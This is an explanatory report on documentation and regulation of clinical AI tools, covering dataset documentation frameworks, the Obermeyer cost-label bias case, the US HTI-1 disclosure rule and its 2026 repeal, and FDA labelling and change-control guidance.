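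Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed 21 experts in fields including medicine, law, privacy, bioethics and machine learning. Their main complaints about existing datasets were unclear descriptions of the data, subjective labels and poorly explained entry criteria. The experts disagreed most about a draft question on the demographics of the team behind a dataset. Most wanted to keep it, but four thought that labels, entry criteria or the team's expertise mattered more. The final version covers both the team's demographics and its expertise.

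The researchers then tried to complete the questionnaire for three public datasets. They had to search official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. They could only guess who had funded Floodlight, and even for MIMIC-III, a well-documented set of hospital records, they could not establish how some of the data had been collected. A hospital would face the same difficulty if it tried to write a datasheet for a vendor's data, so the people who built the dataset need to write it. The test included no private datasets, although most health datasets are private. The team also acknowledged that patients should have more say in future versions of the questionnaire.

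STANDING Together consulted far more widely, with contributions from more than 350 people from 58 countries. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public helped with scope and wording. The first online vote drew 194 people from 25 countries, and the second drew 106. Averaged over the online rounds, about 31% of voters were computer or data scientists, 21% were health professionals and 16% were members of the public. These votes were a weak filter because an item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters opposed it, and no item met that threshold. The main selection took place at a two-day meeting of 26 people in June 2023, where each item needed 70% support. The meeting removed three items and added one.

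Of the 29 final recommendations, 18 are for data holders, who create and release datasets, and 11 are for data users, who build or test tools with them. For example, before testing a sepsis alert, its developer should name the groups of patients for whom it might work less well. The developer should then report the alert's performance in each group, with the uncertainty, and look for performance gaps in groups not named in advance. The developer should also disclose any use of characteristics such as ethnicity, including as a proxy, and explain how the data's original purpose differs from the alert's.

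Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt inquiry rather than serve as a checklist, and they set no pass mark. A data holder who cannot meet a recommendation should say so, explain why and treat the gap as a possible source of harm. A hospital that wants a yes-or-no test for buying a tool must therefore decide for itself which gaps are unacceptable.

A dataset documented with Healthsheet may still not meet the STANDING Together recommendations. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the recommendations into 51 pieces of information and checked five documentation formats for each one. Healthsheet included the most, with 29. Thirteen were in none of the formats, including the creators' competing interests and any bias that labelling might introduce. Splitting the recommendations involved judgement, so the exact score matters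 less than the omissions. The omission of labelling bias is serious, as a well-known case shows.

### How a label entry could have exposed a fault

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so software scores patients to find those most likely to benefit. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

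The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

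The label caused this, because the developer had trained the product to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy for the need for care. But spending also depends on whether people get care. With the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on White patients. The model learned this pattern from the data and gave Black patients lower scores.

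The usual checks would have missed the problem. The developer had excluded race from the inputs, so a list of inputs would not have revealed it. The tool also predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A model card with results by race would therefore have made the tool look fair if it measured performance against cost. Doctors, who reviewed patients from the 55th percentile up, did not correct much of the bias either. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

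To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models to predict different labels from the same kinds of input. They compared the 3% of patients each model rated highest-risk.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
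| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a programme that also aims to save money. A hospital might reasonably prefer either label, but it can choose only if it knows which one the tool uses.

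An entry reading "Label: total cost" would probably not have been enough. Predicting cost was standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading products by how well they did it. Few buyers would have seen anything wrong. A useful entry would have been more like this:

> The label is total medical spending next year, taken from insurance claims and used as a proxy for need for care. Spending also reflects access to care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so scores may understate Black patients' needs. Users should compare illness by race at each score before using the tool.

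Answering Healthsheet's questions would have produced roughly the first two sentences, since they cover whether a label is a proxy and how its creators defined it. The warning is closer to STANDING Together's recommendation that data holders highlight proxy labels at high risk of bias. Alderman and colleagues give cost as a stand-in for need as an example, but they wrote with hindsight and cite the study.

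The developer probably had the data to write the warning at the time. When the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label combining predicted health with predicted cost cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Later work suggests a much smaller check may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a test of this cost-label problem on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, in which its method could identify the least biased of the three labels.

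The published study named neither the product nor its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. A hospital that read about the fault could not tell from the study whether its own software was affected. With a label entry in the software's documents, the hospital would have known where to look.

### How often such documents exist

Dataset documentation appears to be rare in health care. Heinke and colleagues searched papers and GitHub and found 260 completed examples of the five formats, of which 18 described health datasets and only two were Healthsheets. Of 1,332 publications citing the original datasheet paper, 64 contained or mentioned an actual datasheet.

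The searches took place in 2024, before the final STANDING Together recommendations were published that December, and could not find documents that companies keep private. The researchers did not count undocumented health datasets, so the 18 cannot be converted into a percentage. Of the 201 research papers reviewed in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, 61% did not give the number of people in their data. Only 21% reported any demographic information, and 5.5% reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. Most gave the number of documents, such as social media posts or clinical notes, but thousands of posts could come from a few dozen people.

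One reason is the work involved. When Heinke and colleagues prepared a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset, it took more than 15 people over two months. Data holders get little credit for this work, and some have a reason to avoid it. One expert interviewed for Healthsheet could imagine the creator of an odd dataset preferring to hide its peculiarities.

### What a datasheet cannot settle

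Vendors often treat their training data as a trade secret, so they wanted looser requirements for the radiotherapy card by Barragán-Montero and colleagues. Confidentiality is a stronger argument against sharing records than against describing them. For example, the label in the care-management case can be described in one sentence without revealing anything about any patient.

*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that a patient's race or ethnicity may be missing or wrong in the EHR. A developer with such data cannot reliably report who is in the dataset or test the tool by group, but the datasheet should at least explain the gap. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, a review of data on how people walk, recommends distinguishing between details that nobody collected, details that the holder collected but did not release, and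 details left out for ethical reasons. A hospital could ask the vendor to analyze unreleased data, but it would have to test the tool on its own patients if nobody had collected the details.

AI note-writing tools usually run on a general-purpose language model that another company trained on a vast body of text. The hospital cannot inspect that text to find out which patients or kinds of medical writing are missing. It can still request a datasheet for the recordings and notes that the vendor used to adapt or test the product, since the STANDING Together recommendations apply to testing and monitoring data as well as training data. Useful entries would include the speakers' languages and accents, the types of visit, whether the conversations were real or scripted, and who decided what counted as an error.

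## The US disclosure rule for AI in health records and its repeal

A vendor can usually refuse a hospital's request for a model card or a datasheet. Since 1 January 2025, however, US rules have required EHR companies that supply predictive tools with federally certified software to give hospitals 31 items of information about each tool, known as source attributes. ONC, which wrote this requirement, has repealed it with effect from 28 December 2026.

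### What one vendor disclosed before the rule

Epic was already giving its customers a short document about each of its predictive models. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues measured how complete these documents were. They collected 15 published guidelines on what developers should report about a model and merged the overlapping requests, which left 220 separate items. Four reviewers then looked for each item in the documents for 12 widely used Epic models, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

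The median document contained 39% of the items (range 31% to 47%). These rates overstate the gaps, because 77 of the 220 items came from only one guideline each. Only 12 items appeared in ten or more guidelines, and Epic reported many of the common ones in every document. All the documents defined the outcome, stated the intended clinical use and gave an AUROC from internal testing.

At most half of the documents covered external validation, the uncertainty of the results or the handling of missing data. Many also lacked results by race, ethnicity or sex. A hospital could therefore learn how well a model ranked patients in Epic's own test, but often could not tell whether anyone had tested it elsewhere or whether it worked equally well for women and men.

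Lu and colleagues sent their findings to Epic, which updated its documents. The study covered only one vendor. The reviewers checked only whether information was present, not whether it was correct or whether any hospital had used it.

### How HTI-1 worked

ONC certifies health records software, and in 2024 it added disclosure about AI to the conditions for certification. It does not regulate AI vendors directly. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

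The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes ONC, issued the rule as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024). It is known as HTI-1, after the opening words of that title. The rule took effect on 8 February 2024. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide the new information, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

The new duties applied to predictive decision support interventions. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) gives their definition as technology that supports decisions, derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis score clearly qualifies, but a drug interaction warning usually does not, because experts write its rules by hand. HTI-1 set a shorter list of attributes for tools based on handwritten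 rules.

It was less clear whether the rule covered generative AI. *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, a legal article on Mondaq, predicted that it would cover language models if a certified developer supplied them and hospitals used them to support decisions. On that reading, an AI scribe that suggests a diagnosis would probably be covered, while one that only drafts the visit note might not be.

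The 31 attributes fall into nine categories.

| Category | Source attributes |
|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the technical work; the value the tool produces; the type of output, such as a prediction or a recommendation |
| Purpose (4) | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in the decision (to inform, augment or replace clinical management) |
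| Out-of-scope use (2) | Tasks, situations or patients to avoid; known risks, limitations and unsuitable settings |
| Development data and inputs (4) | Inclusion and exclusion criteria for the training data; use of demographic, social or health-status variables as inputs; demographic representativeness of the training data; relevance of the data to the setting of use |
| Fairness in development (2) | Approach to making the output fair; approach to managing or reducing bias |
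| External validation (4) | Source of the data or setting of the test; who carried it out; demographic representativeness of the test data; method |
| Performance (5) | Validity in test data from the same source as the training data; fairness in those data; validity in data from elsewhere; fairness in data from elsewhere; references to studies of outcomes such as deaths or length of stay |
| Ongoing maintenance (4) | How and how often anyone monitors validity; validity in local data; how and how often anyone monitors fairness; fairness in local data |
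| Updates (2) | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance after finding a risk |

The list covered much of what Lu and colleagues had found missing. External validation had its own category, and fairness appeared in three of the nine. But ONC did not say which statistics developers should use to show validity, so an AUROC alone would have been acceptable. The list had no items for the alert threshold, the prevalence or the PPV, so a hospital could read a complete set of attributes and still not be able to predict how many of its alerts would be false alarms.

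The rule also did not require developers to disclose the variable the model was trained to predict. In the care-management case from the previous section, the developer would have had to describe the tool's output, but "a score for likely future health needs" might have passed even though the model actually predicted spending. Duke's version 2 label does better because it has a separate field for the definition of the outcome.

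A developer could also comply without doing some of the testing, because ONC required only disclosure. For at least nine of the attributes, including all those on external validation and those on results in local data, the software could list the information as not available. A buyer who sees "not available" next to "external validation" can still ask why or plan a local trial. That entry is also more honest than the "None" that Aidoc entered under known biases on its CHAI card.

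### Who supplied, read and edited the attributes

The company that held the certificate had to provide the attributes in plain language and keep them up to date for every predictive tool it supplied as part of its certified software. It also had to provide them for any other firm's model that it chose to include in its product.

HTI-1 required the software to make the attributes available to "a limited set of identified users", whom each hospital could choose, but did not require companies to publish them. A hospital could give access to every nurse, or only to its informatics team and AI committee. According to HIMSS, the information could appear on the screen itself, behind a button, or on a linked page.

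The software also had to let the chosen users change the attributes and add new ones. This was potentially the most useful part of the design. Staff at Michigan, for example, could have recorded the sepsis model's threshold and PPV on their own patients, and the next person to review the tool would have found local results beside Epic's. They could have used the same screens to document a tool from another vendor or one they had built themselves. However, HTI-1 placed its duties on software companies, and hospitals were free to ignore the attributes.

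### The duty to manage risk

HTI-1 also required certified developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. Each developer had to analyse a tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, then reduce the risks it found. It also had to have policies and controls for how it acquired, managed and used data.

For a sepsis alert, a robustness check might cover what happens when laboratory results arrive late. If the score falls because a result is missing, the developer could have the software display "insufficient data" instead of a low number. An intelligibility check might test whether nurses understand that a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

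Developers had to review their risk management practices and the source attributes regularly and update them where necessary. They also had to publish a summary of the practices, but only customers had access to the facts about a particular tool. ONC set no minimum level of performance, so a developer with a mediocre model could keep its certificate by analysing the model's risks and documenting them properly.

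The risk-management duty depended less on anyone at the hospital than the duty to disclose source attributes did. Source attributes help only if somebody reads them, whereas a developer that finds and fixes a fault protects patients even if no customer reads the documentation. Evidence that clinicians ignored the attributes would therefore not show that the risk-management duty was useless.

### What the rule left out

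HTI-1 did not cover a tool that a hospital built itself or bought separately from another vendor. According to C&M Health Law, this was true even if the tool used data from the certified record or delivered its results through it. ONC's original 2023 proposal would also have covered tools from other parties that connected to certified software.

The rule could treat products differently even if they looked identical to a nurse. A hospital that used the Epic Sepsis Model in its Epic system was entitled to the attributes. If it bought another company's sepsis score and displayed the alerts on the same Epic screen, that company did not have to provide them. The requirement also did not cover Duke's own Sepsis Watch, although Duke's label shows that a hospital can document its own tools in the same terms.

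These omissions affected many hospitals, since about half of those with predictive AI used other vendors' tools and about half had built some themselves. But most also had some predictive AI from their EHR company, so the rule still covered some of their tools.

### The repeal

ONC published its proposal, known as HTI-5 (HHS, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025), on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. The proposal went well beyond AI. ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the requirements for source attributes, which ONC calls the AI "model card" requirements.

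The final version, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 criteria and revised seven. ONC had scaled back much of the rest of its proposal, but it kept its plan for AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three deletions: the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk-management duty, and the duty to keep both up to date.

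Certified developers must still comply with the rule until 28 December 2026. After that date, they may leave the existing attributes in their software but do not have to correct them. Outdated attributes could then be worse than having none. For example, if a company replaced its sepsis model in 2027 but still displayed the 2026 results, a hospital could mistake them for the new model's results.

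HHS puts the savings from the rule at $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing indefinitely, at a 7% discount rate. This figure covers all the changes to certification, so it does not show what the AI requirements cost. Developers had already paid to build the screens for the attributes, so the repeal mainly saves them the cost of upkeep.

### ONC's reasons

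ONC argued in the Federal Register that clinicians do not have time to read source attributes while caring for patients, and that it knew of no public evidence that anyone had ever opened one. The first point is convincing, because a nurse with a deteriorating patient is unlikely to stop and read how a developer selected training data.

The second point is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had the job of collecting the evidence. The attributes sat inside each hospital's software, where outsiders could not see who opened them. HTI-1 did create a separate scheme under which developers report on the use of certified software, but HHS gave it an initial focus on the exchange of records between systems. EHR companies may well have logs of how often customers opened the attributes. ONC could have asked for those logs before it concluded that the requirement had failed. (A later section covers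 what researchers have found about whether staff read such documents.)

ONC also said that the savings it had forecast had not appeared. When it introduced the requirement, it expected better sepsis care to save up to $3 billion over ten years. The upper figure averages $300 million a year, nearly three times what HHS now expects all of HTI-5 to save annually. If the forecast had been even roughly right, the repeal would cost more than it saves.

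But the attributes had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove them. They could produce savings only if hospitals read them, chose a better tool or adjusted the one they had, treated patients sooner and then saw shorter stays. Few hospitals could have done all that by December 2025. Any savings would also have been hard to trace to the attributes, because many hospitals were moving to version 2 of Epic's model at about the same time. The forecast may have been far too optimistic, but one year of a ten-year period is too short to judge it.

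ONC also complained that the requirement treated competitors unequally. A certified company had to document its sepsis score and manage the risks, while an uncertified rival could sell a similar score without doing either. This was a real defect, and it could have discouraged EHR companies from offering predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, reports that ONC thought the burden was deterring investment.

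ONC could also have addressed the unequal treatment by extending the requirement instead of removing it. Its 2023 proposal would have partly done this by covering other vendors' tools that connected to certified software. But an EHR company cannot easily describe the training data of a rival's model, and ONC had no direct power to make the rival provide that information.

Finally, ONC cited a change in presidential policy. HHS had tied HTI-1 to President Biden's executive orders on racial equity and on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. HTI-5 implements two of Trump's orders, on deregulation and on regulatory barriers to competition. The policy change explains why ONC reopened the subject when it did, but it isn't evidence about whether the attributes were useful.

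### The objections and ONC's replies

Most commenters on the AI proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. They included California's attorney general and the American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body for specialists in health information. Their central argument was that ONC had considered the wrong readers when it judged the attributes. The people who needed the attributes, they said, served on the committees that buy tools and oversee their safety, and would read them in an office.

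The design of HTI-1 supports the objectors. ONC required access only for a limited set of users, an odd choice if the main purpose was to inform every doctor and nurse. Several attributes, such as the update schedule, are of little use in treating a patient but important in negotiating a contract. Most hospitals with predictive AI also had a dedicated committee that could have read the attributes. However, the objectors have not shown that these committees used them, and the lack of public evidence weakens both sides' arguments.

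ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but did not change its decision. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports two of ONC's replies, that it had not seen benefits that justified the cost and that the requirements applied to a relatively limited group of developers. Nonalgorithmic reports a third, that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule.

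The reply about the number of developers is the least persuasive. A few companies supply most US hospitals with their records software, so a rule covering only those companies could relatively easily inform most of the hospitals that use predictive AI. A rule covering hundreds of small vendors would have been fairer but harder to enforce.

ONC did keep the programme's 13 privacy and security criteria. It had proposed to remove them all, but most commenters objected. Providers had warned that without the criteria they would have to check for themselves whether a product had the right protections, and that developers might drop some protections to save money. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to secure such features in a contract.

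Much of that reasoning also applies to AI. A small hospital cannot inspect a vendor's training data or its encryption, and it has little bargaining power over either. But a missing document harms patients only if someone would have acted on it, while a missing security feature exposes them directly. ONC could reasonably have weighed the two differently for that reason, but it would still have needed to explain why the risk-management duty, which did not depend on anyone reading the documentation, should also be removed.

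The companies that had to comply have said little in public about this part of the rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed HTI-5 on the day of its release and noted that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but did not mention model cards or AI in its statement.

### What still applies after the repeal

The main federal rule left for predictive tools outside device law is an anti-discrimination rule that HHS issued in May 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A hospital in such a programme must make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of its patient care decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. These duties have applied since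 1 May 2025.

A federal court struck down the wider rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025 but left its section on decision support tools in place. Nonalgorithmic still described the non-discrimination rule as the federal minimum in November 2026, and ONC relied on that rule in justifying the repeal.

The non-discrimination rule is a poor substitute for HTI-1 because it binds the hospital, while the developer usually has the facts. One of the 31 source attributes listed the demographic variables a tool used as inputs, which the hospital must now find out. After 28 December, the hospital will still have that duty but no guaranteed source for the information. It may also face less pressure to act, because HHS said in 2024 that it might judge a hospital's efforts partly by what the developer had told the hospital.

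A hospital that only fulfilled the duty to look for particular inputs would also miss some of the worst cases. The developer of the care-management product had excluded race from its inputs, so a hospital searching for tools that used race would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but a hospital would have to compare patients' health by race to find the problem. The non-discrimination rule also does not cover a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

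Device law fills part of the gap. Image-triage software must have FDA clearance and a label, which the next section describes. But many of the decision support tools inside health records fall outside FDA review. HTI-1 was most useful for these tools, and ONC's suggestion that the FDA can take responsibility for the safety of algorithms does not hold for them.

State disclosure laws mostly inform patients rather than the hospital committees that buy AI tools. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities that use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients to include a disclaimer, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. Neither law requires anyone to tell a purchasing committee a tool's sensitivity or the population it was trained on. California also requires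 developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, which could help a hospital that is considering an AI scribe. That law does not cover conventional sepsis scores or require developers to publish performance results.

Hospitals can still require disclosure by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to require them again with every update to the model. A contract can also go further than HTI-1 did. It can cover vendors without a certificate and specify the details that ONC left open: PPV and sensitivity at a stated threshold, the prevalence in the test population, the exact label and the version tested. A hospital that already has the attributes for its current tools should save a dated copy before 28 December, to compare later claims with what the developer disclosed while disclosure was compulsory.

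Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to keep their own records, such as how often staff override an alert. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. The pilot concerns payment rather than bedside care, but similar records would show a hospital how often its doctors disagree with a tool, whatever the vendor discloses.

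Large hospital systems can probably negotiate for most of this. A small independent hospital that depends on one company for its records has little bargaining power and may have no one with time to draft the clauses. Most independent hospitals had no predictive AI in 2024, so many will buy their first tools without a federal right to the information that earlier buyers could demand.

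## Documentation for AI regulated as a medical device

The repeal of HTI-1 does not affect device law. A manufacturer must still send evidence to the FDA to sell an image-triage tool in the US, and obtain a certificate to sell one in the EU. Both systems produce far more documentation than a model card contains, but a hospital can read only part of it.

### When software counts as a device in the US

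In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final guidance on how the agency interprets that exclusion. Software escapes device law only if it meets all four criteria, which CITI Program, a training provider, puts in plain terms:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
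2. It works with medical information, such as patient data or trusted clinical references.
3. It supports the clinician's decision and does not drive it.
4. It lets the clinician understand why it made a recommendation.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that an image-triage tool is always a device, because software that processes or analyses a medical image cannot qualify for the exemption. Tools for patients and caregivers generally count as devices too.

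A sepsis score is harder to classify. It may use only the patient's record, and its output goes to a clinician. But for the software to be exempt, the clinician must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and must not "rely primarily" on it, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A nurse who sees only a score of 40 cannot review its basis. The developer makes the initial decision about whether its product is exempt, and files nothing with the FDA if it decides the product is exempt.

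Under the fourth criterion, a developer that explains each recommendation well enough can fall outside device law altogether, and then it no longer has to file test results or publish a summary of them. The on-screen explanation may help a doctor judge one alert, but a purchasing committee cannot learn from it how often the tool is wrong. HTI-5 repeals the source attributes, which provided some of that information.

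The new guidance also loosened the third criterion. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute. The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software a day later, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

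In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards. It has therefore not yet settled what their manufacturers should document.

### What a manufacturer files, publishes and gives to users

Almost all AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k). In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that 668 of 691 devices had done so. The manufacturer sends the FDA a marketing submission, which hospitals do not see in full. It describes the device, its software and its testing, and should also include a risk management file that lists foreseeable hazards and how the manufacturer controls each one.

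The manufacturer usually also has to supply a summary for publication on the FDA's website. A 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to explain why the FDA found the device substantially equivalent to an earlier one, but it can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A manufacturer may instead file a 510(k) statement, promising to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. A hospital that finds no summary can write to the manufacturer, which has 30 days to respond.

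Users receive the labelling, which consists of the instructions and any other written material that comes with the device. By law, it must enable a licensed practitioner to use the device safely and for its intended purpose. Most devices must also carry a unique device identifier, and a new version needs a new identifier. A hospital can use it to check whether its documents describe the version of the software it is running.

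These general rules do not mention training data, patient subgroups or alert thresholds. Some types of device have additional rules, such as those for image-triage software described in the first section. Otherwise the FDA relies on guidance, which does not bind manufacturers.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The most detailed advice is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January 2025 that still appears to be a draft in December 2026. The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* explains that the agency publishes B-list documents "as resources permit", while the A-list contains its priorities. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal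 2027. The agency aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, which for this draft would be spring 2028. Withdrawing a draft or reopening it for comment also counts as acting on it.

The FDA's draft guidance would still not be compulsory once finalised. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended, and a manufacturer can meet the legal requirements in another way.

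The draft covers the whole marketing submission, but its advice on labelling matters most to hospitals. Much of the recommended content overlaps with the general model cards described earlier. The additions deal with things that go wrong during installation and use:

- **Missing inputs.** The label should explain how the loss of an input could affect performance. For a sepsis device, this would tell staff whether to trust a score when the laboratory system is down.
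- **Definitions of inputs.** A hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other the patient's own description. The label should define such terms so that the hospital connects the right field.
- **Operating points.** If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the label should give the performance at each setting, including results for subgroups. It should also explain how users can tell which setting is active.
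- **Minor limitations.** If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the label should mention it, even if the problem is not serious enough for a formal warning. A doctor can then be more sceptical when the device suggests that diagnosis.

The FDA also warns manufacturers that telling users about a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in one group of patients, may not be enough to control it. The manufacturer may have to change the device or narrow its intended use.

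The FDA suggests, but does not require, a model card for the public summary. It recommends covering the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, the demographics of the patients in them, how the manufacturer kept test data separate from training data, and how it will update the model. The agency says model cards can increase users' trust and understanding but cites no study to support this.

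### The FDA's example model card

The draft includes a fictional 510(k) summary containing a completed card for an invented product that screens for "Disease X" using a ten-second heart trace (ECG). In the example, the product's makers tested it on the records of 25,000 patients from five US health systems, with these results.

| | Has Disease X | Does not have Disease X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
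| Positive result | 4,200 | 3,400 | 7,600 |
| Negative result | 800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Sensitivity is 4,200 ÷ 5,000, or 84%, and specificity is 16,600 ÷ 20,000, or 83%. The PPV is 4,200 ÷ 7,600, or 55%. Few real documents include anything as useful as the summary's plain-language version, which states that among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the device correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136.

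Several entries on the card are specific enough to act on. The study excluded patients with pacemakers, so a cardiology clinic would know that the results do not cover many of its patients. The card names the four compatible ECG machines. It also describes a one-month trial at each new site before full use and a performance check every six months, with an automatic email to the hospital and manufacturer if the results are outside the expected range.

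But the card does not state that expected range. It also leaves out three facts that appear elsewhere in the summary:

- The card gives the PPV without the prevalence in the test population, though it does give the prevalence in the training data. One of the study's goals was to show a PPV of at least 50%. At a prevalence of 10% instead of 20%, the same software would have a PPV of about 35% and would miss that goal.
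- The card names an echocardiogram as the reference test but not the cut-off for the disease, which is a heart wall at least 15 mm thick. A hospital that uses a different cut-off would get different results in its own trial.
- The results by race, age, site and ECG machine are in separate tables. A committee that received only the card could not compare groups.

The subgroup tables show why the FDA wants confidence intervals for every result. About 75 of the 25,000 patients (0.3%) are Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. If 20% of them have the disease, the sensitivity estimate for this group is based on about 15 patients. If the device detected the disease in 13 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. The tables contain only placeholders for the intervals because the product is fictional, but a real manufacturer would need to fill them in.

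A hospital should therefore ask for the whole summary as well as the card. The FDA describes the card as an example and not a template.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

A manufacturer may need a new marketing submission when it makes a significant change to a cleared device. AI developers often want to retrain their models, which could lead to repeated reviews. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows the FDA to authorise specified changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make them without a new submission, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

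The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI devices in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final version to 18 August 2025, when the agency reissued it.

The process has six steps. The example is an invented triage device for brain haemorrhage.

1. **List the changes.** The manufacturer describes each change it expects to make. It might plan to retrain the model on more scans of small bleeds and to accept images from an older type of scanner. It could not use the plan to turn the triage device into one that makes diagnoses, because the intended use must stay the same.
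2. **Write the protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and what result counts as a pass. It might require at least 90% sensitivity on scans that played no part in training, with no more than a 1-point fall in specificity. The protocol also covers how it will release the update and inform users.
3. **Assess the impact.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. A model that finds smaller bleeds may also raise more false alarms, for example, and images from an older scanner could add to them.
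4. **Obtain authorisation.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission for the device.
5. **Make and test a change.** If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it, record the results and update the labelling. If the model fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.
6. **Return to the normal rules for anything else.** A change outside the plan may need a new submission, even if the manufacturer considers it an improvement.

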